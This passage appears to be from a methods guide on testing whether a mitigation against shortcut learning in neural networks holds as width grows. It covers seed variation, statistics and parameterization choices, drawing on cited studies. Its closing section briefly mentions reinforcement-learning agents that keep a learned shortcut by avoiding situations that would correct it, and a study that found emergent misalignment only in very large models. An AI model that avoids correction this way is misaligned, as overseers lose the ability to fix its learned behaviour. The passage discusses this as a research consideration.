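The researcher can't simply vary one factor at a time, because, as Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns, this cannot reveal interactions. But she can drop the combinations that don't bear on her claim. Every row of this plan includes runs with and without the mitigation:

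| Question | Settings | Seeds per condition | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect persist with width? | μP, α = 1, widths 128 and 1,024 | 64 | 256 | 8,320 |
| Is the trend smooth? | μP, α = 1, widths 256 and 512 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Does the standard rule change the answer? | Standard, α = 1, width 1,024 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 |
| Does the output scale matter? | μP, α = 0.1 and 10, width 128 | 36 | 144 | 144 |
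| Total | | | 608 | 17,456 |

Excluding tuning, this design uses about a third of the runs and just under half the compute of the full grid, and it has more seeds where they matter most. It cannot show whether the effect of the output scale changes with width.

The plan still supports only a modest conclusion. A non-significant change is not evidence that an effect stayed the same. Krishnamachari recommends deciding in advance how large a change would still count as "the same", then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the mitigation reduces adoption by 30 percentage points at both widths, the 95% interval for the change in its effect is about ±22 points. The researcher could rule out that the effect had vanished, but not that it had halved. Extrapolating to a width of 4,096 with a straight line on a logarithmic width axis gives a predicted effect of 30 points,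 plus or minus 28. Even 20 runs at that width would take more compute than the rest of the plan.

### Variation between seeds

Treating each run as a success or a failure is often realistic, because runs that differ only in their seed can fall into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, some runs did well and others badly, with few in between. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model per size could mistake a change in the probability of success for a threshold in model size.

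The same happened in a language model. Zhao and colleagues randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, all scored around or above chance. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, so it did not come from a strict pass mark.

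An average can hide these differences between runs. If half the runs score 0% on the shortcut test and half score 100%, the mean is 50%, which looks like guessing even though no run scored it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of model size while the mean among successful runs kept rising. Medians can also mislead when there are few seeds. If each run has a 40% chance of success, the median of five runs will still be a success about a third of the time.

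Varying the initial weights or the data order alone can lead to very different outcomes across runs. Gatmiry and colleagues, in the sorting study, varied the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) did the reverse, fine-tuning from identical pretrained weights, and in two configurations one or two of five runs still did much worse than the rest. A study should therefore use separate seeds for weights and data order. Using the same initial weights with and without the mitigation can reduce noise in the comparison. Reusing a seed number across widths doesn't help in this way, because it produces unrelated weights.

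Each run counts as one observation, no matter how many test sequences it is evaluated on. A t-test is also risky when the distribution of accuracies has two peaks, because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows, violating a test's assumptions can make its stated error rates wrong. Comparing the shares of runs in each group and plotting every run is safer. If none of ten runs adopts the shortcut, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. With 36 runs, the limit is 8%.

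### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect fades with width under standard parameterization but not μP | Weaker feature learning, not size itself, causes the fading | Whether hidden activations change less in the wider standard runs |
| The effect fades under both | The mitigation may depend on small size, or the tuning may have drifted | The best learning rate at the largest width |
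| Only the onset time moves | The mitigation delays the shortcut but does not prevent it | A longer run |
| The effect appears at only one output scale | It depends on the regime, so the target model's regime matters | Scales between those tested |
| The outcome depends on the seed | Training can reach both rules, and the mitigation changes the odds | More seeds, and the share of runs in each group |

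The first pattern has occurred in practice. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and measured how much accuracy they lost on the earlier ones. Wider networks forgot less under the NTK parameterization, but extra width did not help under μP. This could explain why one earlier group found that width reduces forgetting, while another found that the benefit disappears with longer training. When Graldi and colleagues repeated the second group's experiment, longer training also changed the tangent kernel more, so those networks were less lazy.

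They also found that the best output scale, about α = 10 on split CIFAR-10, stayed the same across widths. This somewhat supports testing output scales only at width 128, though forgetting is a different problem from shortcut adoption.

### Equal steps, equal loss or equal time since onset

Comparing models at equal steps shows what each does after the same amount of training data, but it can make a delay look like prevention. If the shortcut forms at step 2,000 in the control and step 5,000 with the mitigation, the mitigation will look completely effective in a test at step 4,000.

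Comparing models at the same loss removes some differences in training speed, but models with the same loss can follow different rules. In the mitigated data, a network that follows the shortcut with 90% confidence has a cross-entropy loss of 0.325, and so does a network that gives the correct answer a probability of 72% on every example. The first network scores 0% on the shortcut test and the second scores 100%.

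Comparing models at equal time since onset shows whether they develop in the same way once a feature has formed, but it hides the delay before onset and leaves out every run without onset. If a mitigation stops half the runs from learning the shortcut, looking only at the other half could make the mitigation seem useless. Step counts are also not directly comparable across output scales. Atanasov and colleagues found that networks with different small output scales follow similar paths early in training when time is measured as αηt, where α is the output scale, η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. At the same learning rate, 1,000 steps at α = 0.01 therefore correspond to 100 steps at α = 0.1.

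The researcher should report all three comparisons, along with the share of runs that never reached onset.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the regime of a study only if the paper gives:

- the width, depth and number of heads, and which of them changed with model size
- each layer's initial variance, multiplier and learning rate, at every width
- the output scale, the size of the labels, the loss function and whether the initial output was zero
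- the optimizer, including Adam's ε, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and whether the learning rate multiplies the weight decay
- the number of steps and how often the data repeat
- the settings tried during tuning, the measure used to choose among them and the width at which this was done
- the measured change in hidden activations or the tangent kernel, by layer and width, with its formula
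- the onset measure, its threshold and the spacing of checkpoints
- the result of every run, and what each seed controlled
- the number of failed or excluded runs, with a rule for exclusion set in advance

Failed runs can be informative, though they are easy to leave out. For instance, if wide models diverge only under standard parameterization, an analysis of only the completed runs may be misleading about how width affects the mitigation.

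### What no width sweep can settle

All the models in this study learn from the same kind of data, which contains one shortcut the researcher knows about. A large model trained on natural text may find other shortcuts, and a mitigation aimed at the known one might have no effect on them.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because an agent's behaviour determines what it trains on next. An agent that has learned a shortcut may avoid the situations that would have corrected it. The share of exceptions, which the researcher fixed at 10%, would then change during training, and could do so differently in models of different sizes.

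Small models may also lack the ability being studied. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, one-layer models did perfectly on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but never handled longer ones, however wide the models were. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment consistently only above 200 billion parameters, which may be a similar case. The widest transformer in the hypothetical study has about 17 million parameters.
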